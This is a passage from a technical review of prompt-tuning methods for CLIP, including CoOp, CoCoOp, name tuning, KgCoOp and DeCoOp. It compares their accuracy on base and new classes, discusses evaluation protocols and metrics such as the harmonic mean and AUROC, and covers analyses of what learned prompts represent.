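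It is also unclear whether wrong labels caused the poor result, since neither group tested a corrected training set. Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy on Food101 and OxfordPets stop improving as they added images, and suggested overfitting as a cause. Later results from Li and colleagues suggest that the small number of images matters. With the full Food101 training set, which has about 500 images per class, CoOp reached 87.8% even after they made 40% of the labels wrong at random. Zero-shot CLIP scored 86.1% in another study with the same type of image encoder. If random labelling errors were the main problem, adding so many more should have pushed CoOp well below zero-shot CLIP.

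### Training only the names

The names-only method of Parisot and colleagues trains one vector per class, starting from the average of the word vectors in the class's original name. They trained on half the classes of each of 11 datasets, as in the standard test of new classes, with 16 images per class and a ViT-B/16 image encoder. For comparison, they retrained CoOp with four context tokens initialized to "a photo of a".

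In a second experiment, they continued training on the other half of the classes without access to images from the first half. The average results were:

| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | Names only, "a photo of a" | Names only, engineered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes | 69.4% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| New classes, before training on them | 74.2% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| All classes in one list, before training on the new ones | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.5% | 68.7% |
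| New classes, after training on them | 74.2% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| All classes in one list, after both rounds | 65.2% | 71.7% | 75.7% | 76.3% |

Zero-shot CLIP also used the engineered prompts, which are hand-written and tailored to the dataset, such as "a centered satellite photo of" for EuroSAT.

On base classes, training the names gave almost exactly the same average accuracy as training the context. It did better on cars (80.6% against 77.3%) and aircraft (44.0% against 40.5%), but worse on Food101 (86.5% against 88.0%) and ImageNet (74.7% against 76.4%). The results for aircraft and food agree with those of Wu and colleagues, even though the image encoder and set of classes differed.

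The 74.2% on new classes is zero-shot CLIP's score, because training the other names leaves these classes unchanged. CoOp's shared context could in principle raise that score, but lowered it by 10 points instead. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), which introduced a successor to CoOp, reports a similar drop, to 63.2%. Training the names gives up the chance to improve on new classes, but in these tests CoOp didn't improve on them on average.

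CoCoOp, which adjusts the context to each image, shows that the benefit is possible. In the figures that Parisot and colleagues reproduce, it outscored zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of ImageNet (70.4% to 68.1%) and of the scene dataset SUN397 (76.9% to 75.5%). Its average over all 11 datasets was 71.7%, which was still lower than zero-shot CLIP's.

### Mixing trained and untrained names

Someone who adds "fox" to a model trained on dogs and cats usually wants it to choose among all three, which means comparing trained names with an untrained one. Parisot and colleagues found that training the names raised average accuracy on such mixed lists from 65.2% to 68.7%. The gains were large for Flowers102 (71.4% to 82.6%) and textures (44.5% to 57.6%).

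On three datasets, however, accuracy fell below that of zero-shot CLIP, even with engineered prompts. It dropped from 86.1% to 81.5% on Food101, from 89.1% to 88.0% on OxfordPets and from 65.3% to 63.1% on StanfordCars. CoOp also lost accuracy on Food101 (to 79.9%) and OxfordPets (to 88.2%).

The training loss is a likely explanation. It compares the trained names only with one another, so it doesn't penalise a change that brings all of them closer to food pictures in general. CLIP multiplies cosine similarity by 100, so an extra 0.02 in similarity multiplies a class's odds by e², or about 7. An untrained name could then score lower than a trained one even on pictures of its own class.

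Training on the new classes as well doesn't entirely solve this. After both rounds, accuracy with engineered prompts was still only 87.5% on OxfordPets and 81.6% on Food101, again lower than zero-shot CLIP. Every name now had training images, but names from different rounds had never been trained against each other.

Learning the classes in two rounds worked well for most datasets. Training a new name leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas further training of a shared context can overwrite what it learned before. On the full list, the trained names reached 96.3% on Flowers102, compared with 81.3% for CoOp, and 80.9% on StanfordCars, compared with 71.8%. The choice of prompt mattered less after both rounds, when engineered prompts added 0.6 points on the full list, than when half the names were untrained and they added 2.2 points.

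### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names each one. Parisot and colleagues used OWL-ViT, which builds on CLIP and compares each box with the text vectors of the class names. They tested it on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, many of them rare. Detection papers usually report average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the right objects with few false alarms.

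Training all the names raised average precision from 25.3 to 26.6 in the original detector, while prompt tuning lowered it to 24.4. The differences were larger in a detector already fine-tuned on the frequent and common LVIS classes, where training the names raised average precision from 28.8 to 34.5 and prompt tuning raised it to 31.3. On rare classes alone, that detector scored 17.7 before either method was applied, 28.5 with trained names and 22.4 with prompt tuning. Training the names used a tenth of the LVIS images.

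These figures come from a smaller validation set. On the full set, training the names raised the fine-tuned detector's score from 24.4 to 29.3, and prompt tuning raised it to 26.1. A detector fine-tuned on all classes with all the training data scored 30.5, slightly higher than the detector with names trained on a tenth of the data.

Training the names of some classes can also help an untrained class in the same list, even though the untrained class's own vector stays the same. When Parisot and colleagues trained the names of the frequent and common classes but not the rare ones, average precision on rare classes rose from 17.7 to 20.3. They suggest that the clearer names of the other classes reduced confusion.

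### New classes made from trained words

Trained names can also help a new class if it shares words with the old ones. *Compositional* recognition uses classes such as "wet dog" and "dry cat", which combine an attribute with an object. *Learning to Compose Soft Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) trains a vector for each attribute and each object, then combines them into pairs absent from training. If "wet" and "cat" have both appeared in other training pairs, "wet cat" has two trained vectors even without training images of its own.

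On three benchmarks, this method beat CLIP by an average of 10.9 points and CoOp by 5.8. The scores combine accuracy on seen and unseen pairs, so they do not show the gain on unseen pairs alone. The method only works for classes whose words were trained, so training on "dog" and "cat" would not help with "fox". More recent work still trains the context as well. *Separated Inter/Intra-Modal Fusion Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), for example, puts learnable prefixes in front of the attribute and object words.

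### Keeping trained names close to the originals

Parisot and colleagues found that training the names works less well than prompt tuning when there are only one or two images per class. One way to deal with this is to discourage large changes. Durante, Harries and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Classification of Interactive Activities of Daily Living (InteractADL)*, introduced Name Tuning, which keeps the original word vectors and adds a trainable offset εᵢ to the name of each class. All offsets start at zero, and the loss includes a penalty on their size:

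loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · Σᵢ ‖εᵢ‖²

A name stops moving when the pull from the images equals the penalty's pull back to the original, which is α times the length of the offset. For the same pull from the images, a tenfold increase in α shortens the offset to a tenth. α was chosen separately for each dataset and number of images, using a validation set.

Durante and colleagues also trained the context and the names together, which they call CoNa. When α is very large, the names barely change and CoNa becomes CoOp. When α is zero, the names are completely free and CoNa is much like the variant of Wu and colleagues that trains both parts of the prompt. Values in between let the names change to a limited extent.

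They mostly tested videos of human activities, which CLIP can classify by averaging the vectors of several frames. On MOMA sub-activities, a dataset of short actions with many similar classes, zero-shot CLIP scored 37.9%. Training gave these results:

| Shots | CoOp, shared context | CoOp, class-specific context | Name Tuning | CoNa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 31.5% | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 44.2% |
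| 4 | 43.3% | 37.4% | 44.6% | 46.5% |
| 8 | 45.6% | 40.5% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 49.2% | 49.7% |

Training both parts worked best here, but not on Kinetics-100, another video dataset. With one example per class, Name Tuning scored 73.2% there, CoOp 70.0% and CoNa 69.9%. With 16 examples per class, Name Tuning and CoNa both scored about 78%, and CoOp scored 76%.

On still images, the results again depended on the subject. Name Tuning beat CoOp on flowers at every training size, from 76.2% against 74.9% with one image per class to 95.0% against 93.6% with 16. On pets it lost at every size, by 4.4 points with one image and 1.1 points with 16. The weakness with very few images therefore appears on some datasets but not all, at least when training penalizes large changes.

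The original names are useful as a starting point too. When Durante and colleagues initialized the name vectors randomly and removed the penalty, accuracy on MOMA sub-activities was lower. They did not test Name Tuning with wrong labels. The penalty should limit how far a few bad examples can move a name, but it would also limit useful corrections.

### Separate context for every class

Class-specific context did poorly on MOMA sub-activities, especially with few examples. It has to learn each class's context from random starting values, without help from the other classes. Name Tuning also has separate parameters for each class, but it avoids most of this drop in performance by starting from a working prompt.

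In the original CoOp experiments, Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness with few images. With more images, class-specific context performed better than shared context on StanfordCars, Flowers102, FGVCAircraft, and the texture and satellite image datasets. Shared context remained better on ImageNet, Caltech101, and the datasets of scenes, human actions, pets and food.

This split resembles the one for trained names without label noise. Flowers and aircraft benefit from separate parameters for each class, whether those parameters change the name or the words in front of it, while pets and food do better with shared parameters. Part of the benefit of training names may therefore come from the separate parameters rather than from correcting the names.

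### What the trained names mean

A trained name vector usually doesn't match any word exactly, so Parisot and colleagues looked for the closest known name. They put each trained name after "a photo of a", ran the phrase through the text encoder, and compared the result with the text vectors of 3,031 object names. This is more informative than comparing individual word vectors because many names consist of several tokens.

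Some changes made obvious sense. The LVIS class "arctic", a type of shoe, moved closest to "boot". Several British names moved towards American ones, such as "postbox" towards "mailbox" and "wall socket" towards "outlet", probably because American English is more common in CLIP's training data. Names of rare classes also tended to move further than those of frequent classes.

Other changes exposed problems in the data. In CODA, a dataset for self-driving cars, "tricycle" moved towards "rickshaw" and "cart", which better described the labelled vehicles. The trained name for "traffic light" had little to do with ordinary traffic lights because the training examples were mobile traffic lights and some mislabelled objects. A name that moves far can indicate a bad label or an unusual set of images because training fits the name to those images. For the same reason, trained names work poorly when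 labels are noisy.

Trained names can also lose their meaning. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *LiteEmbed*, trained a new name for anarsa, an Indian sweet that CLIP never recognised correctly, by maximising the name's similarity to a few pictures. CLIP then recognised every test picture of anarsa. But when they did the same for malapua, a similar-looking sweet, accuracy on anarsa dropped to 30% because the two names' vectors almost coincided. The closest names to anarsa were now savoury snacks that look like it, rather than other sweets. The anarsa vector's highest cosine similarity to any ordinary CLIP text vector had fallen from about 0.93 to 0.29.

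This training was unusually prone to such problems because it rewarded similarity to one class's pictures without comparing them with other classes. Parisot and colleagues used a loss that makes this comparison. LiteEmbed adds two losses to address the problem. One keeps the new name close to broader categories such as "Indian sweet", and the other pushes it away from similar-looking classes such as malapua. A language model suggests both the broader categories and the similar-looking classes.

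On 80 Indian dishes, zero-shot CLIP scored 39.1%. Training the class names only to maximise their similarity to the training pictures raised this to 45.3%. Adding a loss based on broader categories raised it to 52.6%, and adding another based on similar-looking classes raised it to 69.1%. The names trained with all three losses were the most accurate but the least similar to the pictures, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.65 for the similarity loss alone. A name needs to fit its own class better than other names do, and moving it closer to the pictures doesn't ensure this.

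Fixed names can limit accuracy when classes are rare or recent. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight datasets of such classes, with four images per class. CoOp averaged 44.0% and LiteEmbed 58.7%. On TV100, a dataset of television series that CLIP had not seen, CoOp scored 1.1%, zero-shot CLIP 2.6% and LiteEmbed 35.7%. Learning a shared context may help little if a title means nothing to CLIP. LiteEmbed also used the language model's suggestions, so trained names may not explain the whole difference.

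In some datasets, the classes have no known names. *Multi-Class Textual-Inversion Secretly Yields a Semantic-Agnostic Classifier* (2024) learns a token for each such class using an image-generating model, and adds a training term that keeps the classes apart. The usual form of CoOp can't be applied to these datasets because it needs class names to put after the context.

### A context trained alongside altered names

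Suppose training changes both the context and the word vectors for "dog" and "cat", and someone then adds the class "fox". The word vectors for "fox" are unchanged, but the context was trained only with altered ones. It may therefore suit "fox" less well than a context trained with fixed names.

No published experiment appears to have trained both the context and the class names and then tested on new classes. Wu and colleagues trained both, but tested only classes from the training set. Parisot and colleagues tested new classes, but kept a hand-written context, and they suggest combining trained names with prompt tuning as future work. Some of the video tests by Durante and colleagues use classes that other studies treat as "unseen", but CoNa trains on five labelled examples of each of these classes before the test, so all of their names have been trained.

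It isn't obvious that training the context and class names together is harmful. In a very simplified model, each class vector is the sum of a shared context value and a name value, and every class, old or new, needs to increase by 3. Training only the context raises it by 3, which gives a new class the full correction, while training only the names gives a new class none.

If the context and the class names are trained at the same learning rate, all K training classes contribute to the context's updates, but only one contributes to each name's. The context therefore moves K times as far as any single name and rises by 3K/(K + 1). With two classes, it rises by 2, so a new class misses a third of the full correction of 3. With 50 classes, it rises by 2.94, and the shortfall is negligible. Training the names might also leave the context better suited to new classes, because the names could absorb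 changes that suit only particular training classes.

In the real text encoder, however, the effect of a context depends on the name that follows it and isn't simply added to the name's effect. A context that works well with an altered "dog" could therefore work badly with an ordinary "fox".

A direct test would train the context and names together on the base classes, then evaluate on the new classes using their ordinary names. Comparing the result with CoOp would show whether training the names makes the context transfer better or worse, and comparing it with "a photo of a" would show whether the trained context helps with new classes. Repeating this for several values of α in CoNa would show how far the names can move before accuracy on new classes drops.

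## Tests on classes and datasets absent from training

The standard test of a tuned prompt on new classes is still the one Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained the prompt on half of each dataset's classes, called the base classes, and scored the two halves separately. They used 11 datasets and 16 training images per base class.

All methods used the ViT-B/16 image encoder, and the tuned prompts had four context tokens that started as "a photo of a". The averages over the 11 datasets were:

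| Measure | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes | 69.34% | 82.69% | 80.47% |
| New classes | 74.22% | 63.22% | 71.69% |
| Harmonic mean | 71.70% | 71.66% | 75.83% |

CoOp's harmonic mean is 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 71.66, almost the same as zero-shot CLIP's. Its loss of 11.0 points on new classes offsets its gain of 13.4 points on base classes. An arithmetic mean would put CoOp slightly ahead, 73.0% to 71.8%, because it doesn't penalise the imbalance between base and new classes.

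The order of averaging also affects the score slightly. The table averages the accuracies first and then takes the harmonic mean. Averaging the harmonic means of the individual datasets instead gives 71.6% for zero-shot CLIP and 70.8% for CoOp. *ProCAP* (2026) reports both versions for its newer prompt-learning method, 81.33% and 81.12%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between papers may therefore come only from the order of averaging.

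Zero-shot CLIP scores 4.9 points higher on the new classes, so the two halves are not equally difficult. Comparing CoOp with zero-shot CLIP on the same classes is therefore a better measure of the harm from tuning than the 19.5-point gap between CoOp's scores on the two halves.

### Differences between datasets

CoOp scored lower than zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of every dataset, but the size of the loss varied enormously:

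| Dataset | CoOp's gain on base classes | New: zero-shot CLIP | New: CoOp | New: CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +4.04 | 68.14% | 67.88% | 70.43% |
| OxfordPets | +2.50 | 97.26% | 95.29% | 97.69% |
| Caltech101 | +1.16 | 94.00% | 89.81% | 93.81% |
| Food101 | −1.77 | 91.22% | 82.26% | 91.29% |
| EuroSAT | +35.71 | 64.05% | 54.74% | 60.04% |
| SUN397 | +11.24 | 75.35% | 65.89% | 76.86% |
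| FGVCAircraft | +13.25 | 36.29% | 22.30% | 23.71% |
| StanfordCars | +14.75 | 74.89% | 60.40% | 73.59% |
| Flowers102 | +25.52 | 77.80% | 59.67% | 71.75% |
| DTD | +26.20 | 59.90% | 41.18% | 56.00% |
| UCF101 | +14.16 | 77.50% | 56.05% | 73.45% |

Accuracy on new classes fell by only 0.3 points on ImageNet, but by 18.7 on the texture dataset DTD and 21.5 on the human-action dataset UCF101. One possible reason is that the context was trained on 500 very different classes in the base half of ImageNet, so it had to suit many kinds of name. The base half of DTD has only about two dozen classes, all of them textures.

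The number of classes can't fully explain the losses on new classes. OxfordPets has only about 19 base classes and lost 2 points, while SUN397 has about 200 and lost 9.5. How much the prompt had to change may also matter. The three datasets with the smallest losses also had small gains on base classes, perhaps because "a photo of a" already suited them. But Food101 lost 9 points on new classes with no gain on base classes, and EuroSAT lost about as much after gaining 36 points on base classes. The distorted similarities that Jung and Lee found between unseen classes don't explain why some datasets lose more than others.

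*Prompt Pre-Training with Twenty-Thousand Classes for Open-Vocabulary Visual Recognition* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) greatly increased the number of training classes, to over 20,000, by tuning 16 context tokens on ImageNet-21K with 16 images per class. Ordinary CoOp would need more than 300 GB of GPU memory for this, because backpropagation requires storing about 15 MB of the text encoder's intermediate results per class. Ren and colleagues therefore compared the correct class with only 999 random others at each training step, and raised the scores of these wrong classes to make up for the missing ones.

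The resulting prompt averaged 67.0% on ten other datasets, compared with 63.9% for a CoOp prompt tuned on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. A prompt tuned on DTD, a much narrower dataset, scored 33.4% on Flowers102, where a hand-written prompt scored 61.8%. Both results fit the idea that variety in the training data helps. But the larger training set also had about 20 times as many images, the loss was different, and its 20,000 classes probably include more of the things in the test datasets.

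### Later runs of the same test

The figures above date from 2022, and later runs of CoOp have lost less accuracy on new classes. In *PPOM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 80.91% on base classes and 70.01% on new ones, a harmonic mean of 75.07%. The survey by Cui and colleagues lists 82.63% and 67.99%. Zero-shot CLIP reaches 74.22% on new classes, so CoOp's loss there is 4 or 6 points in these results instead of 11. CoOp's harmonic mean is also clearly higher than zero-shot CLIP's.

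Scores on individual datasets changed even more. In the run by Wang and colleagues, CoOp scored 77.61% on the new classes of UCF101, about the same as zero-shot CLIP, and 48.67% on those of DTD. It scored 45.87% on those of EuroSAT, lower than in 2022. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* reports about 55% for CoOp on new DTD classes, but may have split the classes differently.

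The training settings probably explain part of this. Wang and colleagues list about 8,000 trained parameters for CoOp, which corresponds to 16 context tokens instead of four. On StanfordCars, their prompt scored 9 points lower than the 2022 prompt on base classes and 9 points higher on new ones, as one would expect if training had moved it less from its starting point. The average effect has the same direction in all these runs, but its size varies between them.

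The protocol has hardly changed. *PPOM* and *ProCAP* use it with the same 11 datasets and image encoder. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to HyCoCLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a curved space. Tonoy and colleagues apply it to a ResNet-50 with 1, 4 and 16 shots. Marouf and colleagues still reprint the zero-shot figures from 2022, and Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*. They also ran CoOp on a newer encoder, where it lowered accuracy on new classes from 85.8% to 81.3%.

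### CoCoOp's image-dependent context

Zhou and colleagues blamed CoOp's losses on its fixed context, which training optimises for one particular set of classes. CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) changes the context for every image. A small network called the Meta-Net takes the image vector f and produces a vector π(f) of the same size as a word vector. CoCoOp adds this vector to each of the M context tokens:

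vₘ(f) = vₘ + π(f), for m = 1, …, M

The Meta-Net has two layers. The first reduces the 512 numbers of the image vector to 32, and the second expands those 32 back to 512. Training adjusts the 34,816 numbers in the Meta-Net and context tokens together, while the encoders and class names stay fixed.

On average, CoCoOp was 8.5 points more accurate than CoOp on new classes and 2.2 points less accurate on base classes. Its larger number of parameters doesn't explain the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context tokens, or 30,720 parameters, its accuracy on new ImageNet classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%, while CoCoOp reached 70.43%. They suggest that a context describing the image, like a caption, depends less on the training classes. The comparison supports using the image, but it doesn't show that the Meta-Net has learned anything like a description.

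CoCoOp still scored lower than zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of seven datasets. On FGVCAircraft, it recovered only 1.4 of the 14 points that CoOp had lost.

CoCoOp's main drawback is that it needs more computation than CoOp. CoOp's class vectors are the same for every image, so the text encoder processes each class name once per batch during training and only once in total afterwards. CoCoOp's vectors depend on the image, so they can't be stored in advance, and the encoder has to process every name again for each image, even after training. With 500 classes and a batch of 32 images, it processes 16,000 prompts instead of 500. To limit memory use and training time, Zhou and colleagues trained CoCoOp on one image at a time for ten epochs.

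### Transfer from ImageNet to ten other datasets

When Zhou and colleagues applied prompts tuned on ImageNet to the other ten datasets, they compared only CoOp and CoCoOp, which makes it impossible to see whether either was better than no training. Cui and colleagues added the zero-shot figures:

| Test dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 92.94% | 93.70% | 94.43% |
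| OxfordPets | 89.07% | 89.14% | 90.14% |
| StanfordCars | 65.29% | 64.51% | 65.32% |
| Flowers102 | 71.30% | 68.71% | 71.88% |
| Food101 | 86.11% | 85.30% | 86.06% |
| FGVCAircraft | 24.87% | 18.47% | 22.94% |
| SUN397 | 62.62% | 64.15% | 67.36% |
| DTD | 44.56% | 41.92% | 45.73% |
| EuroSAT | 47.69% | 46.39% | 45.37% |
| UCF101 | 66.77% | 66.55% | 68.21% |
| Average | 65.12% | 63.88% | 65.74% |

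CoOp averaged 1.2 points below zero-shot CLIP, a much smaller loss than on new classes in the other test. Its loss on new ImageNet classes was also small, which suggests that tuning a prompt on many varied classes causes only a limited loss of accuracy on others. CoOp did best on everyday objects, pets and scenes, and worst on aircraft models. Wang and colleagues measured a CoOp average of 64.91%, even closer to zero-shot CLIP.

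After tuning on ImageNet, CoCoOp beat zero-shot CLIP by an average of 0.6 points across ten other datasets, but most of that gain came from SUN397. On the other nine, its average advantage was less than 0.2 points, so the tuning brought almost no general improvement, even though CoCoOp adapts its context to each image.

### How new the new classes are

Zero-shot CLIP has an unfair advantage in the test on new classes. CoOp learned its prompt from only the base half of the classes, while CLIP's developers, according to Zhou and colleagues, intensively tuned the hand-written prompt for each dataset using all the test classes.

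Tailored prompts appear to have only a small advantage over the plain "a photo of a", which scored 1.1 points lower in experiments by Parisot and colleagues. CoOp's average loss on new classes was ten times that difference.

In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) argue that CLIP almost certainly saw most of the benchmark classes during pre-training. To remove this knowledge, they weakened the parameters that mattered much more for the benchmark classes than for other data. They then trained 13 few-shot methods on the altered model. CoOp's accuracy, averaged over seven datasets and 1 to 16 shots, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%.

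Every class in this experiment had training images, so it doesn't measure transfer to new names. It suggests that prompt tuning relies mostly on what CLIP learned about a class in pretraining, and that a shared context would do little for a name CLIP never learned. The drop in accuracy may overstate this, because the altered model scored 0.035% before few-shot training, far worse than guessing. The procedure may therefore have done more than erase what CLIP had learned. As a check, Kravets and colleagues trained smaller CLIP models from scratch without certain ImageNet classes and found a similar pattern.

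### Scoring all the classes together

The standard test scores the training classes and the new classes separately, so a model tuned on dogs can get a perfect score even if it would label every fox a dog when given both names. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues checked for this confusion by having models choose from all the class names at once. Average accuracy was 65.22% for zero-shot CLIP, 65.55% for CoOp and 69.13% for CoCoOp.

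If CLIP classifies an image correctly when choosing from the full list of classes, it also does so when choosing only from the half that contains the image's class. So if the halves have equally many test images, accuracy on the full list cannexceed the mean of base and new accuracy. The three methods scored 6.6, 7.4 and 7.0 points below that limit. Confusion between the halves lowered accuracy substantially in these runs, but it affected all three methods about equally and did not change their order.

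Another weakness of separate scoring is that it reveals whether an image belongs to a base or a new class. Using CoOp's prompt for base classes and the hand-written prompt for new ones would give accuracies of 82.69% and 74.22%. The harmonic mean would be 78.2%, well above CoCoOp's, without any extra training. Bensaid and colleagues similarly train a linear classifier for the base classes on image vectors from CLIP and a second encoder, and use zero-shot CLIP for the new classes. This gives a harmonic mean of 80.9%, although the method learns nothing about new classes. They conclude that the test "measures the zero-shot quality of the text head", meaning CLIP's ability to classify from names alone.

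When base and new classes share a single list, a system that uses a different prompt for each group must first decide which group an image belongs to. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) began with a simple rule in *DECOOP*. If zero-shot CLIP's most likely class is a base class, the final prediction uses CoOp's prompt, and otherwise it uses the hand-written prompt. This raised accuracy on the full list from 65.57% with CoOp alone to 68.03%.

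Their complete method, DeCoOp, trains prompts for this decision:

1. It divides the base classes into pretend base classes and pretend new classes. It does this three times, so that every base class plays the part of a new class at least once.
2. For each division, it tunes a detector prompt. The loss rewards confident predictions on pretend base images and spread-out predictions on pretend new ones.
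3. It tunes a second prompt to go with each detector. This prompt learns the correct labels for images that the detector accepts as base, and imitates zero-shot CLIP on the others.
4. At test time, the detector with the highest score passes the image to its partner prompt. If no detector's score reaches a threshold, hand-written prompts classify the image.

The table below gives average results over the 11 datasets. The harmonic mean still combines separate accuracies on the base and new classes. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a random image from a base class gets a higher "base" score than a random image from a new class, so guessing would give 50%.

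| Method | Harmonic mean | Accuracy on all classes | AUROC, base against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, one prompt | 70.84% | 63.92% | 80.67% |
| Zero-shot CLIP, several prompts | 71.65% | 65.39% | 81.65% |
| CoOp | 72.14% | 65.57% | 75.81% |
| CoCoOp | 74.72% | 67.67% | 78.72% |
| DeCoOp | 76.13% | 69.69% | 91.57% |

CoOp made base and new images harder to tell apart. When choosing from the full list of classes, it was 57.73% accurate on new classes, compared with 65.49% for zero-shot CLIP. CoOp's overall accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than that of several hand-written prompts. DeCoOp's accuracy was 2 points higher than CoCoOp's, and it was the most accurate method on every dataset except OxfordPets. Its lead in accuracy is much smaller than its lead in AUROC, partly because an image that goes to the right prompt can still get the wrong class name. On EuroSAT, DeCoOp took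 34 seconds, compared with 62 for CoCoOp and 14 for CoOp.

A better harmonic mean doesn't guarantee better accuracy on all classes together. On DTD, CoOp and zero-shot CLIP had nearly equal harmonic means, 57.2% and 57.3%, but CoOp was 3.6 points more accurate on all classes together. On SUN397, SHIP, a method that generates artificial image vectors for classes without pictures, had a slightly higher harmonic mean than zero-shot CLIP but was 2.2 points less accurate on all classes together.

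In *OpenworldAUC*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that this mismatch is always possible. For example, adding the same amount to the score of every base class leaves the order within each half unchanged, so the harmonic mean stays the same even if the model now classifies every fox as a dog.

They also object to accuracy on the full list, because it depends on how many test images come from each half. If the halves are equally large, the 2024 figures imply that CoOp classified about 73.4% of base images correctly and zero-shot CLIP about 62.4%. CoOp would then lose its lead if more than about 59% of the images came from new classes. Someone who expects to add many classes later might be better off without tuning.

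Hua and colleagues propose an alternative measure that uses random pairs of one base image and one new image. A pair counts as correct only if the model classifies each image correctly among the classes of its own half, base or new, and gives the base image the higher "base" score. The result therefore doesn't depend on the proportion of base and new images. On this measure, zero-shot CLIP scored 47.8%, CoOp 47.6% and DeCoOp 58.8%. Their own method, which trains separate prompts for detection and for the base classes, reached 60.9%. Like DeCoOp, it puts the names of new classes after a hand-written prompt instead of a tuned one.

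## Diagnosing and repairing the loss on new classes

CoOp does not change the image encoder, so its loss of accuracy on new classes must come from the text vectors. Researchers have looked for the cause in the learned prompts and in how training changes them. Most proposed repairs keep the tuned prompt close, in some sense, to "a photo of a".

### Reading the learned prompts

Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary word nearest to each context token, which ignores how the text encoder combines the tokens. A token near "paw" could affect the encoder's output in a way unrelated to paws, so the nearest words are weak evidence of what the prompt does.

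Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, examined the output instead. Their method, PromptSpLiCE, describes each class vector as a mixture of ordinary words:

1. It takes the 10,000 most frequent words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of images with text, and computes CLIP's text vector for each.
2. It subtracts the average word vector from every word and class vector, because CLIP's text vectors have a large component in common, and rescales the results to length one.
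3. It looks for non-negative weights u that rebuild the class vector z from the word vectors, the columns of C. A penalty on the total weight sets most of the weights to zero:

minimise ½‖Cu − z‖² + 0.01 · Σⱼ uⱼ

Kamiya and colleagues did this before and after CoOp training on 11 datasets, with 16 images per class and a ResNet-50 image encoder. Of the ten words with the largest weights before training, an average of 1.6 were still in the top ten afterwards. The average was 3.1 on OxfordPets and 0.3 on EuroSAT. Across all datasets, an average of 6.8 of the ten dropped below rank 100. For the EuroSAT class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" were replaced by "defend" and "baseman". For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" moved up.

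Rebuilding a tuned vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98 takes about 450 words, so the top ten are a small part of the description, and finding "baseman" among them doesn't show that the tuned prompt now means "baseman". Because many words have similar vectors, a slight change in the class vector can also make the method swap one word for another. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge this instability but don't measure how much of the turnover it causes.

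They do offer a geometric reason why odd words might gain weight. Let f be the image vector, s its cosine with the class vector z, and c a word vector. Adding a little of the word changes the similarity between image and class in proportion to

f·c − s · (z·c)

If s is 0.25, a relevant word with z·c = 0.8 and f·c = 0.2 gives zero, because the class vector already points that way. An unrelated word with z·c = 0 and f·c = 0.05 gives 0.05, so adding it helps more. However, the formula assumes that training can adjust each class's word weights directly, while CoOp can only adjust context tokens that all classes share.

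Datasets whose descriptions changed more also gained more accuracy from CoOp (r = 0.64), but this is weak evidence because there are only 11 datasets and EuroSAT is at the extreme. The study didn't test new classes. Across the same datasets, the number of surviving words correlates at only about −0.4 with CoOp's 2022 losses on new classes, which were measured on a different CLIP model. Strange words in a prompt's description are therefore a poor predictor of whether the prompt will transfer badly.

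### Distance from the hand-written prompt

*Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* used a simpler measure, the distance between the tuned class vectors and those from hand-written prompts. Datasets with a larger distance tended to have a larger relative loss on new classes. DTD had the largest distance and the largest loss, with CoOp losing 20.6% of zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on new classes. Increasing the training images from 4 to 16 per class raised CoOp's average accuracy on base classes from 78.4% to 82.6%, but accuracy on new classes stayed at 68.0%.

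The paper's method, KgCoOp, adds the squared distance to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/N) · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖²

Here N is the number of base classes, wᵢ⁰ is the vector from the hand-written prompt, and λ is 8. Since the wᵢ⁰ never change, the penalty takes almost no compute. Training takes 6 milliseconds per image, the same as for CoOp, compared with 160 for CoCoOp.

KgCoOp scored 80.7% on base classes and 73.6% on new ones, against 82.6% and 68.0% for CoOp in the same comparison. Its accuracy on base classes was 1.9 points lower than CoOp's, but it recovered 5.6 of the 6.2 points that CoOp had lost on new classes. On new classes, it beat zero-shot CLIP on seven datasets but remained below it on Flowers102, FGVCAircraft, UCF101 and DTD, with a gap of 4.9 points on DTD.

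On ImageNet, the class vectors needed to move only a little. The squared distance after training was 0.18 without the penalty and 0.006 with λ = 8, which for vectors of length one means turns of about 24 and 4 degrees. KgCoOp still kept 3.4 of CoOp's 4.0-point gain on base classes, because small turns are enough with CLIP's scale of 100. Most of CoOp's movement was thus of little use even for the classes in the training set. On new classes, KgCoOp scored 70.0%, better than both CoOp (66.3%) and zero-shot CLIP (68.1%).

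The penalty covers only the base classes, so in theory a prefix could preserve the text embeddings of "dog" and "cat" and still damage that of "fox". The recovery on new classes suggests that this seldom happens, and that a shared prefix affects trained and untrained names in similar ways.

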